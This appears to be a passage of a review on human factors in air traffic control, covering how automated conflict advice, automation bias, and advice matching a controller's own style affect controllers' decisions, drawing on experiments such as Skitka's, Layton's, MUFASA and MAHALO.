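A difference of ninety milliseconds hardly matters to a controller who has minutes to resolve a conflict. The result is more useful as a warning about interpreting response times, because a controller who takes longer over a proposal labelled "AI" may be giving it the same weight as any other proposal and just being more careful. The study can't show how much the advice changed people's answers, because nobody judged the X-rays without advice.

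Advice can also bias people towards one answer before they weigh the evidence. Boag and colleagues describe a medical imaging task in which a cue indicated the correct diagnosis 65% of the time. People shifted their bias towards the diagnosis it indicated, so they needed less further evidence to choose it. In the 2021 conflict task, Strickland and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the recommendation had this effect, and found no support for it. This may be partly because the recommendation appeared with the aircraft, so people had no opportunity to lean towards an answer beforehand. A controller who sees a proposal before studying the traffic does have that opportunity.

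### From a yes-or-no answer to a manoeuvre

None of the 24 participants was described as a controller, and professionals would probably be harder to mislead on such simple pairs. Boag and colleagues report that experts built up evidence from medical images more efficiently than novices. If controllers do the same with aircraft, the gap between their unaided rates would be wider, and wrong advice would need more influence to change their answers. Controllers would also be less likely to encounter an aid that outperforms them. Experiments with licensed controllers better indicate how often such errors happen at work.

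The 2021 task also left out the hardest judgements. Aircraft in conflict would have passed within 1.5 nautical miles of each other and the others would have stayed at least 8.5 miles apart, so no pair came near the 5-mile limit. Two jets that will pass 4.8 miles apart look almost the same as two that will pass 5.2 miles apart, so the gap between the rates would be small and a little influence could decide the answer. The harm from wrong advice may exceed 16 points in cases like these.

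Each trial contained only one pair of aircraft, so participants never had to search for a conflict. In real traffic, an alert may save a lot of time by directing the controller to the right pair. Strickland and colleagues think an aid that did this reliably would probably make people faster. It would also be harder to compare with the unaided condition, because an unaided controller might never have looked at that pair.

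Participants in the 2021 experiment also learned immediately when they had made a mistake, and the aid failed on one decision in ten. Controllers get much less feedback. If a proposed turn is longer than necessary, the aircraft still pass safely and nothing shows that a shorter turn would have worked. Because controllers see fewer failures, they have less reason to avoid using the advice directly, so excitation may be more common at work than in the experiment.

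Controllers can also take longer to decide. Psychologists developed these models for decisions that typically take less than a second and a half. Boag and colleagues found that the models also fit decisions averaging 2 to 10 seconds, and simulations suggest that they can give sensible results even when a decision has several hidden stages. But a single race is at best a rough description of planning a manoeuvre, which may involve checking other traffic, trying out a heading and waiting for a pilot to reply.

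Boag and colleagues point out that inhibition may make correct answers unacceptably slow when people have to respond quickly. In the noiseless example, a person with a deadline of 1.2 seconds would have time to give the correct answer unaided, at 1.0 second, but not when inhibition delays it to 1.25 seconds.

The biggest difference is that a controller has to choose a manoeuvre as well as recognise a conflict. The model can handle this by adding an accumulator for each option. Suppose a controller is considering three ways to separate the 737 and the 777. The unaided rates are 2.0 for turning the 777, 1.9 for turning the 737 and 1.5 for a delayed descent. Without advice, the controller turns the 777 after one second.

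The system now proposes turning the 737. With the same inhibition as before, I = 0.4, the rates for the other two options fall to 1.6 and 1.1, and turning the 737 wins after 2/1.9 = 1.05 seconds. This inhibition was too weak to change a clear judgement about a conflict, but it changes the choice between two good solutions and delays the controller by only a twentieth of a second. If both turns are safe, the choice won't count as an error. Conditioning could therefore be strongest where several solutions are almost equally good, and neither error rates nor response times would show it.

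The model also assumes that the controller already has the options in mind. This was true in the conflict task, because each answer had a key. But a proposal may introduce a manoeuvre that the controller had not thought of, such as a small turn for each aircraft. Excitation and inhibition describe how advice changes the race between existing options, but not how a new option enters it.

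## How often does wrong advice lead people astray?

Participants in the 2021 conflict task and in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching study judged one thing at a time and usually resisted wrong advice. People handling several tasks at once have followed most of the wrong advice they received, but they still did better overall than people who received no advice.

### A net gain with large losses inside it

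The clearest example is the experiment mentioned earlier from *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka. In a task loosely modelled on flying, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who didn't look in time missed the event.

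Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenter warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong direction on another six.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
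|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right direction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong direction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

(The 6.0 is what remains of the unaided total after subtracting the other two rows.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directions. *Automation* also gives 65% as their accuracy on the unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44 out of six, which is an accuracy of 59%.

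Right advice raised these students' performance by about 13 percentage points per event, and a failure of the aid lowered it by about 52. By the calculation used in the earlier invented example, the aid would break even at a reliability of about 80%, and it was right 88% of the time. If it had been right only 75% of the time and the students had used it in the same way, they would have done better without it.

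The total would be a poor way to score a controller because it counts every event equally, and eleven slightly shorter detours don't make up for one loss of separation.

The experiment's apparent result also depends on which figures people quote. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which appears to be the journal version, emphasises that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. In their pooled analysis for the FAA, Rein and colleagues recorded no effect for the journal article, a value they had to estimate from incomplete figures. The totals in the table amount to a benefit of about half a standard deviation.

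On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that 82% of its directions were right when 94% were. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints tended to follow more of its wrong directions (correlation 0.66). But they answered that question after the task, so they may partly have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

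Controllers often work in pairs. Skitka's follow-up experiment tested whether a second person helps catch such errors, using 144 students, some working alone and some as pilot and co-pilot. The second person made no detectable difference. Across all the crews, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directions. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they were often looking elsewhere, as a coordinating controller may be when dealing with the next sector.

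### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to find a new route for a flight when storms blocked the planned one. This takes more judgement than pressing a button when a gauge turns red. The task was closer to traffic flow management than to keeping two aircraft apart, because the pilots had time to draw several routes and compare them.

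Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning tool. All three showed the same maps, weather and forecasts, and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route. They differed in how much the computer suggested:

- In the drawing version, pilots built a route themselves by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
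- The automatic version had both of these functions, and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the computer found a problem with the original one.

The researchers wanted to exploit a weakness in the computer, which treated the weather forecast as certain even though summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it therefore suggested an eastern route between two severe Texas thunderstorms, when a western route was better.

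One pilot in ten took the eastern route with the drawing version, three in ten with the on-request version and four in ten with the automatic version. Conditioning in the automatic version was therefore 30 percentage points (40% − 10%). But with groups this small, a gap that large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

The pilots' behaviour before choosing is more informative. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out different kinds of route in detail, compared with five with the drawing version and three with the on-request version. So they were not simply clicking "accept". Several plotted a western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight and ruled it out. They then went back to the eastern route without asking whether the storms beside it were a bigger problem. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he would prefer the western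 route.

The pilots treated the suggested route as the default, so they looked for a reason to reject the alternative, found one, and never tested the suggested route the same way. This is a different failure from not checking, and a record of whether people opened other options would have made these pilots look careful.

Some pilots also chose poor routes without a suggestion. One pilot with the drawing version arrived at the same eastern route by choosing each leg separately and never comparing the whole route with a western one. Another drew a path around the entire storm system that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

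Two of the other flights show how much depends on the quality of the suggestion:

| Flight | What pilots chose | Drawing | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Chicago area | Computer's route, one of several good ones | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Chicago area | Slower route, against the computer's advice where it gave any | 4 of 10 | at most 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
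| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Computer's poor route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On the flight from Oakland, the storms looked smaller to the south, but a southern route ran into headwinds. It took about eight minutes longer than the northern one and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots with the drawing version never looked at the wind map. The computer's suggestion accounted for the wind, which spared the other pilots this mistake.

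On the flight from Portland, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Most of those with a computed route saw on the national map that it cleared the weather and took it. Six of the ten who had to draw their own route stayed farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues explain this by how the drawing version worked. To pick the next point, pilots had to zoom in on the place where the shorter route turned close to the storm, and looking at it made them wonder whether the forecast might be wrong.

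The conditioning here was 70 points, more than twice that on the flight with the bad suggestion. Some of the 70 points may only reflect how rarely a hand-drawn route matches a computed one point for point. But every route was acceptable, so the tool's largest effect would not have shown up in an error count.

### Licensed controllers

Experiments with controllers have found both harm and benefit from imperfect aids. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found harm when they tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposal to let pilots choose their own headings, levels and speeds and keep their own separation from other aircraft. Controllers would manage the flow of traffic and intervene only if two aircraft came too close.

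The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with a reliable conflict aid than without one. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked manually. Free Flight may make this kind of miss more likely, because a controller who has issued no instructions has less reason to know where each aircraft is going next.

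Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, examined whether the way an aid fails matters. Reliable automation again helped controllers detect conflicts better and sooner, but their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. There was a marginal trend towards worse performance with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that raised false alarms.

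People can do worse with an unreliable aid than with a reliable one, yet no worse than with no aid. Rein and colleagues compared the aided and unaided results from a 2010 paper by the same two researchers, which again tested certified controllers. An aid that caught two-thirds of the conflicts and raised no false alarms made little difference to performance (0.07 standard deviations). Another aid, which caught every conflict but gave false alerts a quarter of the time it alerted, improved performance by 0.49 standard deviations. The misses seem to have cancelled most of the benefit, while the false alarms did not. The second aid was also somewhat more reliable overall (75% against 67%), which may account for part of the difference.

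Those aids only pointed out conflicts. The FAA tested a tool that also proposed solutions. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) reports how twelve certified controllers used it in 50-minute simulations of high-altitude sectors of the Kansas City centre. During each run, traffic rose from 30% to 150% of the number of aircraft at which the sector's overload alert is set.

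The tool offered resolution advisories once a controller had begun to enter an instruction. Some suggested a level meant for traffic going the other way. The controllers disregarded these and chose another level, which took extra time. They had fewer short-range conflict alerts when the advisories were available, which suggests they resolved conflicts earlier. Their workload did not change, and neither did the time and distance aircraft flew in the sector.

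This is good evidence that controllers do not accept whatever a tool proposes. But the fault was easy to spot, because controllers apply the rule about levels and directions all day and the proposal itself showed the wrong level. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch a fault caused by a wrong wind forecast or an aircraft that the software has left out.

In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested reliable and unreliable advisories with 24 participants, who handled either medium or heavy simulated traffic. Each participant worked manually, with a reliable aid, and with an unreliable aid that left either a short or a long time before a secondary conflict.

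Participants performed better and had a lower workload with the aid than without it, at both traffic levels and even when the aid was imperfect. They trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it just as much. Trapsilawati and colleagues recommend such aids for future use, as long as they stay reliable enough to help.

The FAA obtained a similar result for conflict detection. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) planned to compare different levels of reliability in the American conflict probe, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, but technical problems kept its reliability low in more runs than they intended. Their eight controllers still performed better with the probe when its alerts appeared on the display of the controller who talks to the pilots. When the alerts appeared only on the other team member's display,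 the controllers did not use them.

Even so, the controllers found the large number of yellow alerts in the older software a nuisance and a distraction. The probe shows a red alert when it predicts that two aircraft will lose separation, and a yellow one when only the margins around their predicted paths come too close.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things. Trapsilawati and colleagues and Willems and colleagues found that imperfect aids improved performance overall, while Metzger and Parasuraman found that an inaccurate aid harmed performance on a particular conflict. These findings are compatible, since Skitka's students showed both effects in the same session. For a safety case, however, the failures deserve more weight than their share of the total, because one missed conflict can end in a collision.

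Rein and colleagues compared people with and without an aid in 34 sets of results from 12 studies. Differences in the aid's reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in how much it helped. The 65% reliability threshold they derived could plausibly lie anywhere from 39% to 72%. They could not have estimated a threshold without the only two studies that found an aid did harm, both of which came from one research group using similar tasks.

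One of the two studies tested students in simulated flight with aids that were right 60% of the time. An aid that caught every problem but raised a false alarm on 80% of the occasions when nothing was wrong made the students' performance more than two standard deviations worse. An aid that missed 80% of the problems but never raised a false alarm had mixed effects. Rovira and Parasuraman's controllers showed the reverse pattern, coping better with false alarms than with misses. The number of false alarms may explain the difference, since an aid that sounds almost all the time gives people very little information.

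People tend to check a more reliable aid less, but greater reliability can still reduce the number of wrong proposals they follow. The students in Skitka's study followed about four wrong directions per 100 events. If the aid had given only one wrong direction per 100 events, they could have followed at most one, even without checking at all. But the remaining failure may do more damage, because people who have stopped checking can be slow to recover.

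Access to the underlying information did little to prevent errors. Skitka's students had gauges on the same screen as the aid and knew that the gauges were accurate. Layton's pilots all had the same weather maps, but their results differed on the flight from Portland because drawing a route made pilots look at the right part of the map while they still had a choice to make. Rein and colleagues included only studies in which people could see the raw data and knew that the aid could be wrong, so their threshold does not apply to systems whose proposals a controller cannot check.

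In Skitka's study, students followed 65% of the wrong directions and missed 41% of the unannounced events. This suggests that a wrong proposal can be less safe than a missed conflict, even though it gives the controller something to check. A person who gets no direction is freer to notice the gauge than one who has been given a ready answer.

Where the evidence against a proposal can be found probably matters more. If a proposed level is wrong for the direction of flight, the evidence is in the proposal itself. If a system proposes climbing the 737 into the A320's level, the controller has to look at another aircraft's label. When a proposal rests on a bad forecast, as in Layton's experiment, nothing on the display contradicts it, and the person has to remember that forecasts can be wrong. The experiments roughly fit this order, but they differ in too many other ways to establish it.

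Time pressure may contribute to these errors, but people also make them without it. Skitka's students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, while Layton's pilots could take their time, and four out of ten with the automatic version still took the bad route. Under pressure, people may also stop using advice. Some of the controllers in the FAA's simulation said the advisories were less useful when they were very busy, and most thought the tool showed too much information and took too many steps.

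### Does expertise protect?

Expertise protects people only when they use what they know at the right moment. Any of Layton's pilots could have explained that a thunderstorm may not follow its forecast. Those who drew their own route on the flight from Portland acted on that knowledge, but most of those with a computed route gave no sign of considering it. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' flying experience and their performance.

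*Automation* also reports that automation bias remained a problem in a parallel NASA simulation, in which professional pilots worked in two-person crews. The controllers who did worse with an inaccurate aid than without one were also experienced. Their skill may even have widened the gap by raising their performance without the aid.

The FAA's twelve controllers, by contrast, rejected the wrong levels. A student who had never learned which levels belong to which direction would have had no reason to object. Expertise should therefore help most against proposals that break a familiar rule, and least against those that a competent colleague might plausibly make. None of these experiments tested this, which would require giving students and controllers the same faulty proposals, some with obvious faults and some with hidden ones.

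Experienced controllers can also lose separation when their conflict detection tool is working as designed. *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) examines real cases of this over Sweden in 2011 and 2012. The paper's suggested explanation is the trade-off mentioned earlier between examining a tool's alerts and scanning the traffic oneself.

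## Why do controllers turn down good advice?

Developers of conflict-resolution tools have long worried that controllers will refuse proposals that would have worked. Eurocontrol saw signs of this with CORA, a tool that gave controllers a ranked list of solutions modelled on the methods most of them use. In small trials, experienced controllers liked the tool overall, but they sometimes doubted that a proposed solution would work, and they spent a lot of time searching the list for one they preferred. Preferences also varied by place. Controllers from Lisbon tended to turn aircraft, while those from Malmö tended to change their flight levels.

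Westin (2017) suggests in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, that controllers may refuse a proposal because they would have solved the conflict differently. The conflict between the 737 and the 777 has several safe solutions. Controllers who want little monitoring afterwards might turn one jet well behind the other, while those who would rather share the delay between the two flights might turn each jet slightly. A program that minimises fuel could propose either solution, and a controller who prefers the other would see an odd choice with no stated reason.

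*Strategic conformance* is the match between a system's proposed solution and how the individual controller would solve the problem. It covers both the manoeuvre (turn the 737 behind the 777) and the apparent reasoning (slower aircraft go behind faster ones). Controllers can't observe the reasoning, so they infer it from the manoeuvre, as they would with a colleague. Advice that matches a controller's style is called *conformal*.

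### Controllers' own solutions, replayed

Testing whether the match matters requires a system that solves conflicts exactly as a particular controller would. Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst had no such system, so they simulated one for a European project called MUFASA. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland, with two and a half years' experience on average, first solved a series of conflicts without advice. About three weeks later, they worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions to the same conflicts. The other half were colleagues' solutions, which also worked but differed in the aircraft chosen, the kind of instruction or the direction.

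The researchers rotated the maps and renamed the waypoints to disguise the repeats. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised any proposals as their own. All the aircraft flew at one level, so the only solutions were changes of heading and speed. The traffic moved at four times its real speed, and the controllers had 15 seconds to respond to each proposal.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
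|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating (standardised) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

Controllers therefore cared about style even when safety was not in question. They had been told in the briefing that every proposal would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and encouraged to find the solution they preferred. It made no detectable difference whether an unanswered proposal lapsed or took effect automatically, probably because controllers usually responded within the 15 seconds allowed.

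The researchers were most struck that controllers rejected their own solutions 64 times out of 256, accepting them only 75% of the time. Whether that is a lot of rejections depends on how often the controllers would have repeated those solutions without advice. If they would have done so 90% of the time, the proposals made them less likely to choose their old solutions, and conditioning is 75% − 90%, or −15 percentage points. If they would have done so only 60% of the time, the proposals made them more likely to choose their old solutions, and conditioning is +15 points.

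The second case is more likely. Westin later analysed the unaided recordings from this and two further experiments, in which each controller had solved the same conflict four times. He counted controllers as consistent if they did the same thing at least three times. Most were consistent about broad choices, such as whether to pass in front or behind, but only a few were consistent about the type of instruction and its direction. Controllers accepted exact replays of their own solutions 75% of the time, which may therefore be more often than they would have repeated those solutions unaided.

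Controllers' acceptance of their colleagues' solutions is stronger evidence that proposals influence them. In more than half of these cases, they approved a manoeuvre that differed from the one they had chosen in the same situation three weeks earlier. If they would have chosen it unaided 20% of the time (a hypothetical figure), the proposal raised that rate by about 37 percentage points. The experiment is known for what controllers rejected, but it also suggests that a proposal can change their choices a great deal.

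The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted 74.6% of proposals in the busier scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. Westin's thesis suggests two possible explanations. Time pressure may have led controllers to accept proposals before fully evaluating them, or they may have evaluated proposals properly in both cases but used the spare time in quiet traffic to try alternatives. The busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts, which may explain part of the difference.

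### Three possible explanations

In a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested whether controllers had rejected their own solutions because they solve conflicts inconsistently, because they distrust machines or because the display didn't show them enough. The fourteen Swedish participants included five experienced controllers and nine trainees about to start on-the-job training.

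To study consistency, the researchers gave each participant the same right-angle conflict four times without advice. Every participant repeated some feature of their solution in at least three of the four runs, but the feature differed between participants. Seven usually turned their chosen aircraft behind the other one, and four usually turned it in front. Only three regularly turned the same aircraft to the right.

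This makes a controller's "own style" hard to define. Suppose a controller turns the 737 to the right so that it passes behind the 777. The controller's habit could be to move the 737, to turn aircraft right, to make the aircraft that turns pass behind the other, or to let the 777 cross first. A system that had learned the first habit might propose turning the 737 left, in front of the 777. One that had learned the third might propose turning the 777 behind the 737. Each proposal matches the recorded solution in one respect, but the controller could reasonably reject both as unlike their own.

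Asking controllers about their habits may not help much. Seven participants regularly solved the conflict by sending aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve it, nobody chose that solution and four chose to send B behind A.

In the test of the second explanation, the five experienced controllers received proposals labelled as coming from either automation or another controller. They accepted 19 out of 20, rejecting only a controller's own solution that had the automation label. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human proposals as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. This slight preference did not carry over into what they accepted. Similarly, the source of the X-ray advice made no detectable difference in van Maanen and colleagues' study.

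Five people are too few to rule out a bias against machines. Their near-total acceptance also did not always mean agreement, because two of them said they had accepted proposals they disagreed with. One participant wrote, "Had no reason to distrust them." The timing of the proposals may have contributed to their acceptance. Proposals appeared 20 seconds into each run, whereas the controllers had first acted on the conflict after 53 seconds on average when they worked unaided. Many probably saw a complete solution before they had one of their own.

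The study of the nine trainees tested the third explanation. They used two versions of a display that marks safe headings and speeds. One version showed the whole range of speeds at once, and the trainees found it more cluttered but said it made the reasons for a solution easier to understand. Even so, they accepted 72% of proposals with each version. They accepted 14 of 18 conformal proposals and 12 of 18 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

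The richer display also seemed to encourage some trainees to use speed changes more. Westin points out that a solution recorded with one display may therefore not be the one the controller prefers with another. A centre that replaced its displays might have to relearn its controllers' preferences.

Inconsistency has the most support of the three explanations, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment did not show that the least consistent controllers rejected their own solutions most often.

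### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, tried to generate personalised advice with machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that 34 controllers took part. They analysed data from 32, eighteen in Italy and fourteen in Sweden. The project's design guidelines, by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give 36 participants in the main text and 35 in the abstract. In both accounts the participants were operational controllers, much more experienced than the group at Shannon, averaging about 21 years in Italy and 16 in Sweden.

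Each controller first solved six conflict scenarios six times each, without advice. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn whenever it found a conflict. They saw two of the original scenarios nine times each, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation.

The personal advice was based on the controller's own earlier solutions, and the group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. The optimised advice was not based on controllers' preferences. It came from a program that learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

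Controllers could accept a proposal or change it. A "nudge" changed the heading by a few degrees but kept the same aircraft and direction of turn. A larger change could reverse the direction or replace the turn with a change of level. Only the controllers in Sweden could reject a proposal and give an instruction to the other aircraft instead.

| Site and conflict | Agreement with the advice | Average change to the proposed separation |
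|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° crossing | Optimised higher than personal and group | Optimised 0.5 miles, group 1.5, personal 1.6 |
| Italy, 134° crossing | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° crossing | Personal and optimised higher than group | Personal 0.7 miles, group 1.5, optimised 2.0 |
| Sweden, 134° crossing | Personal and group higher than optimised | Largest for optimised |

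Personalisation helped in Sweden, where controllers also responded faster to personal than to group advice in the first conflict. Controllers in Italy preferred the optimised advice in one conflict. In the other, they had no overall preference, and their reported workload tended to rise as the advice became less personal, though no two conditions differed reliably.

The personal advice did not always closely match how each controller worked. The researchers had only six examples of each conflict from each controller, too few to train an individual network well. They therefore based the personal advice on patterns in the recordings, but most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice. The result from that conflict is weak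 evidence against strategic conformance, because controllers liked best the advice they found most familiar.

"Optimised" also meant different things at the two sites. In Italy, the program proposed a small turn early and aimed for a separation of about 7 miles. In Sweden, it waited until about a minute and a half into the scenario or later and aimed for more than 10 miles. A controller who normally leaves 7 miles could reasonably find the Swedish proposal wasteful.

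Separation was one of the preferences that mattered most. Westin and colleagues divided the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their usual separation margin was to the optimised target. Where the groups differed, the closer group usually responded more favourably. The evidence is only suggestive. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four conflicts allow 84 comparisons, of which eleven were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance.

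If controllers mainly care about separation, a system may not need to imitate everything they do. It could optimise the route and let each controller set the preferred separation margin. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes a related compromise by Guleria and colleagues, who scored possible solutions for both efficiency and similarity to the controller's habits. Controllers liked the most similar solution best, with a balanced one close behind and the purely efficient one less popular.

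### When explanations reduce agreement

*Transparency* is how much the display shows the operator about what the system proposes and why. People often expect it to increase acceptance because they assume controllers reject good advice when they don't understand it.

MAHALO tested this with three displays. The first showed only the proposed heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third also included a short text explaining the solution, including its target separation.

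More transparency did not significantly improve any of the responses overall, and the trend was slightly negative. In the second Italian conflict, agreement with the group advice rose as the displays became more detailed, but agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made it easier for controllers to compare the proposed separation with the one they preferred. With the most detailed display in that conflict, controllers whose own margins were close to the optimised target typically left the proposed separation unchanged, while those whose margins were further from the target typically changed the separation by 2.6 miles.

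An explanation can reasonably lower acceptance. If a controller rejects a proposal after learning that it adds an unnecessary three miles, the display has been useful. Acceptance is therefore a poor target for transparency. A better target would be how well controllers tell good proposals from bad, but MAHALO could not measure this because it didn't deliberately include unsafe proposals.

For the same reason, one of the project's conclusions goes too far. Cocchioni and colleagues write that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. That may be true of what controllers want, since they have little use for an explanation of a turn they were about to give anyway. But a controller can't know in advance that the system is right, and an explanation is one way to find out. The same guidelines recommend that a system explain its advice when it departs from the controller's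 preferences. This would help with disagreements, but controllers would get no explanation when they and the system make the same mistake.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) found more favourable effects. The participants were eleven experts, mostly instructors at the French civil aviation school, and ten students near the end of their training. One condition showed only the system's preferred solution and the instructions needed to carry it out. The other added a heatmap of the alternatives the system had tried, with safe paths in green and dangerous ones in red.

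The heatmap lowered mental workload, as estimated from brain activity, and made participants more willing to use the tool. Both effects were modest (p = 0.034 and 0.048). The heatmap did not change how much participants thought the tool would improve their work. The researchers varied the order, but each person contributed data from only one scenario per display, so a slightly easier scenario could have affected an individual result.

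Expertise made a larger difference than the heatmap. Students expected the tool to affect their work more than experts did, and in interviews they were more open to both displays. The experts worried about losing time and control, and said the algorithm missed some of their strategies, such as sharing penalties among several flights. They preferred the plain solution because the heatmap could clutter the screen and hide important information. The questionnaires showed no reliable difference between experts and students in how the heatmap affected their willingness to use the tool, but with 21 participants, the study could easily have missed one.

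The experts may be reluctant because they have firmer habits, which would make conformance matter more to them. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes two controllers who fit this idea. One was highly consistent and accepted the other's solutions only when they looked identical to their own. The second had less radar experience and sometimes adopted the first controller's solutions because they seemed more efficient.

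The pattern is less clear in the larger experiments. The controllers at Shannon had only a few years' experience but strongly preferred their own solutions, while the five experienced Swedes accepted almost all the advice. MAHALO's Italian controllers had the most experience and preferred the optimised advice in one of their two conflicts. Consistency may matter more than years of service, and an experiment that gave novices and experts the same proposals could separate the two effects.

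### Is it better to propose what the controller would have done?

Advice in the controller's own style has two advantages. It is easier to judge because the controller already knows what can go wrong with a familiar manoeuvre and what to monitor afterwards. If the system has identified the controller's preference correctly, the advice also does little to condition the decision. In the race model described earlier, it supports the option that is already ahead, so it seldom changes the outcome.

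The response times from MUFASA fit this view. Controllers both accepted and rejected replays of their own solutions faster than those of their colleagues' solutions (6.0 seconds against 7.2 for rejections). If they had simply let their own solutions through, only the acceptances should have been faster. Westin had expected controllers to reject their colleagues' solutions faster, because a badly matched proposal should be quick to dismiss. Perhaps a familiar manoeuvre takes less time to evaluate, whether the controller accepts or rejects it. Westin suggests another explanation, that some of the rejected replays were poor examples of the controller's style.

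The danger is that a familiar proposal gives the controller less reason to look for a problem. Suppose a controller overlooks a climbing aircraft in 5% of the conflicts where one matters, and a separate program does so equally often. Both will miss it in only 0.25% of cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but could miss it in as many as 5% if the program learned to overlook it from the controller's own record. The program's proposal would then match the controller's plan, and the controller might feel more confident even though the match added no new evidence.

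Westin proposes that a system should copy only good and safe habits, and depart from the controller's style when the usual solution is unsuitable. A system that had learned the controller's habits could also explain why the expected turn would be a mistake this time. The design is reasonable, but it depends on a safety check that does not learn from the controller. It also doesn't settle how to handle habits that are safe but inefficient, which a system might repeat for years because nobody objects.

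None of these experiments could measure how often controllers would miss a mistake in familiar advice, because the proposals in MUFASA and its follow-up were all safe and MAHALO included no deliberately unsafe ones. A direct test would put the same fault into proposals in the controller's own style and in a colleague's style, then compare how often controllers caught it. If they caught fewer faults in proposals in their own style, the extra acceptance would reduce safety.

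Westin and colleagues propose using the system as a kind of trainer that starts with highly conformal advice and gradually makes it more efficient as trust develops. The 2025 survey also describes this approach as promising. It could help controllers change inefficient habits, but it is deliberate conditioning, and it relies on trust that controllers gave the system while it was imitating them. The thesis acknowledges that conformance can raise trust regardless of how well a system performs, and raises the question of whether it is ethical to influence people in this way. Telling controllers when and why the advice is changing would at least let them judge the new advice on its merits.

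### What a rejection says about the controller

A controller who rejects or changes a proposal may still have been influenced by it. Suppose a controller would have turned the 777 unaided, but the system proposes a 20-degree turn for the 737, and the controller turns the 737 by 15 degrees instead. MAHALO would have classed this as a nudge. The controller changed the angle, but the system's proposal determined which aircraft turned. In Italy, controllers had to work with the aircraft the system had picked, so their changes could not show whether they would have chosen the other one.

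A proposal can affect controllers even when they refuse it. In Cartocci and colleagues' interviews, participants reported that a proposal different from their own sometimes made them doubt their solution, especially if they were students. A controller who then hesitates has less time to carry out the original plan.

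## What happens to situation awareness when the system proposes or resolves?

Controllers have to know the traffic well to spot a bad proposal, and they get much of that knowledge from doing the work themselves. A controller who resolves a conflict between two aircraft unaided also has to check the traffic above and below them, and later remembers some of that traffic.

Suppose that a minute later the system proposes sending another aircraft down to level 350, where the second 777 is flying. A controller who solved the first conflict will probably remember the 777. One who only approved a proposed turn has to check for traffic at that level, and has less reason to suspect there is any. If the controller approves the second proposal without checking, they will know even less about the traffic when the third one appears.

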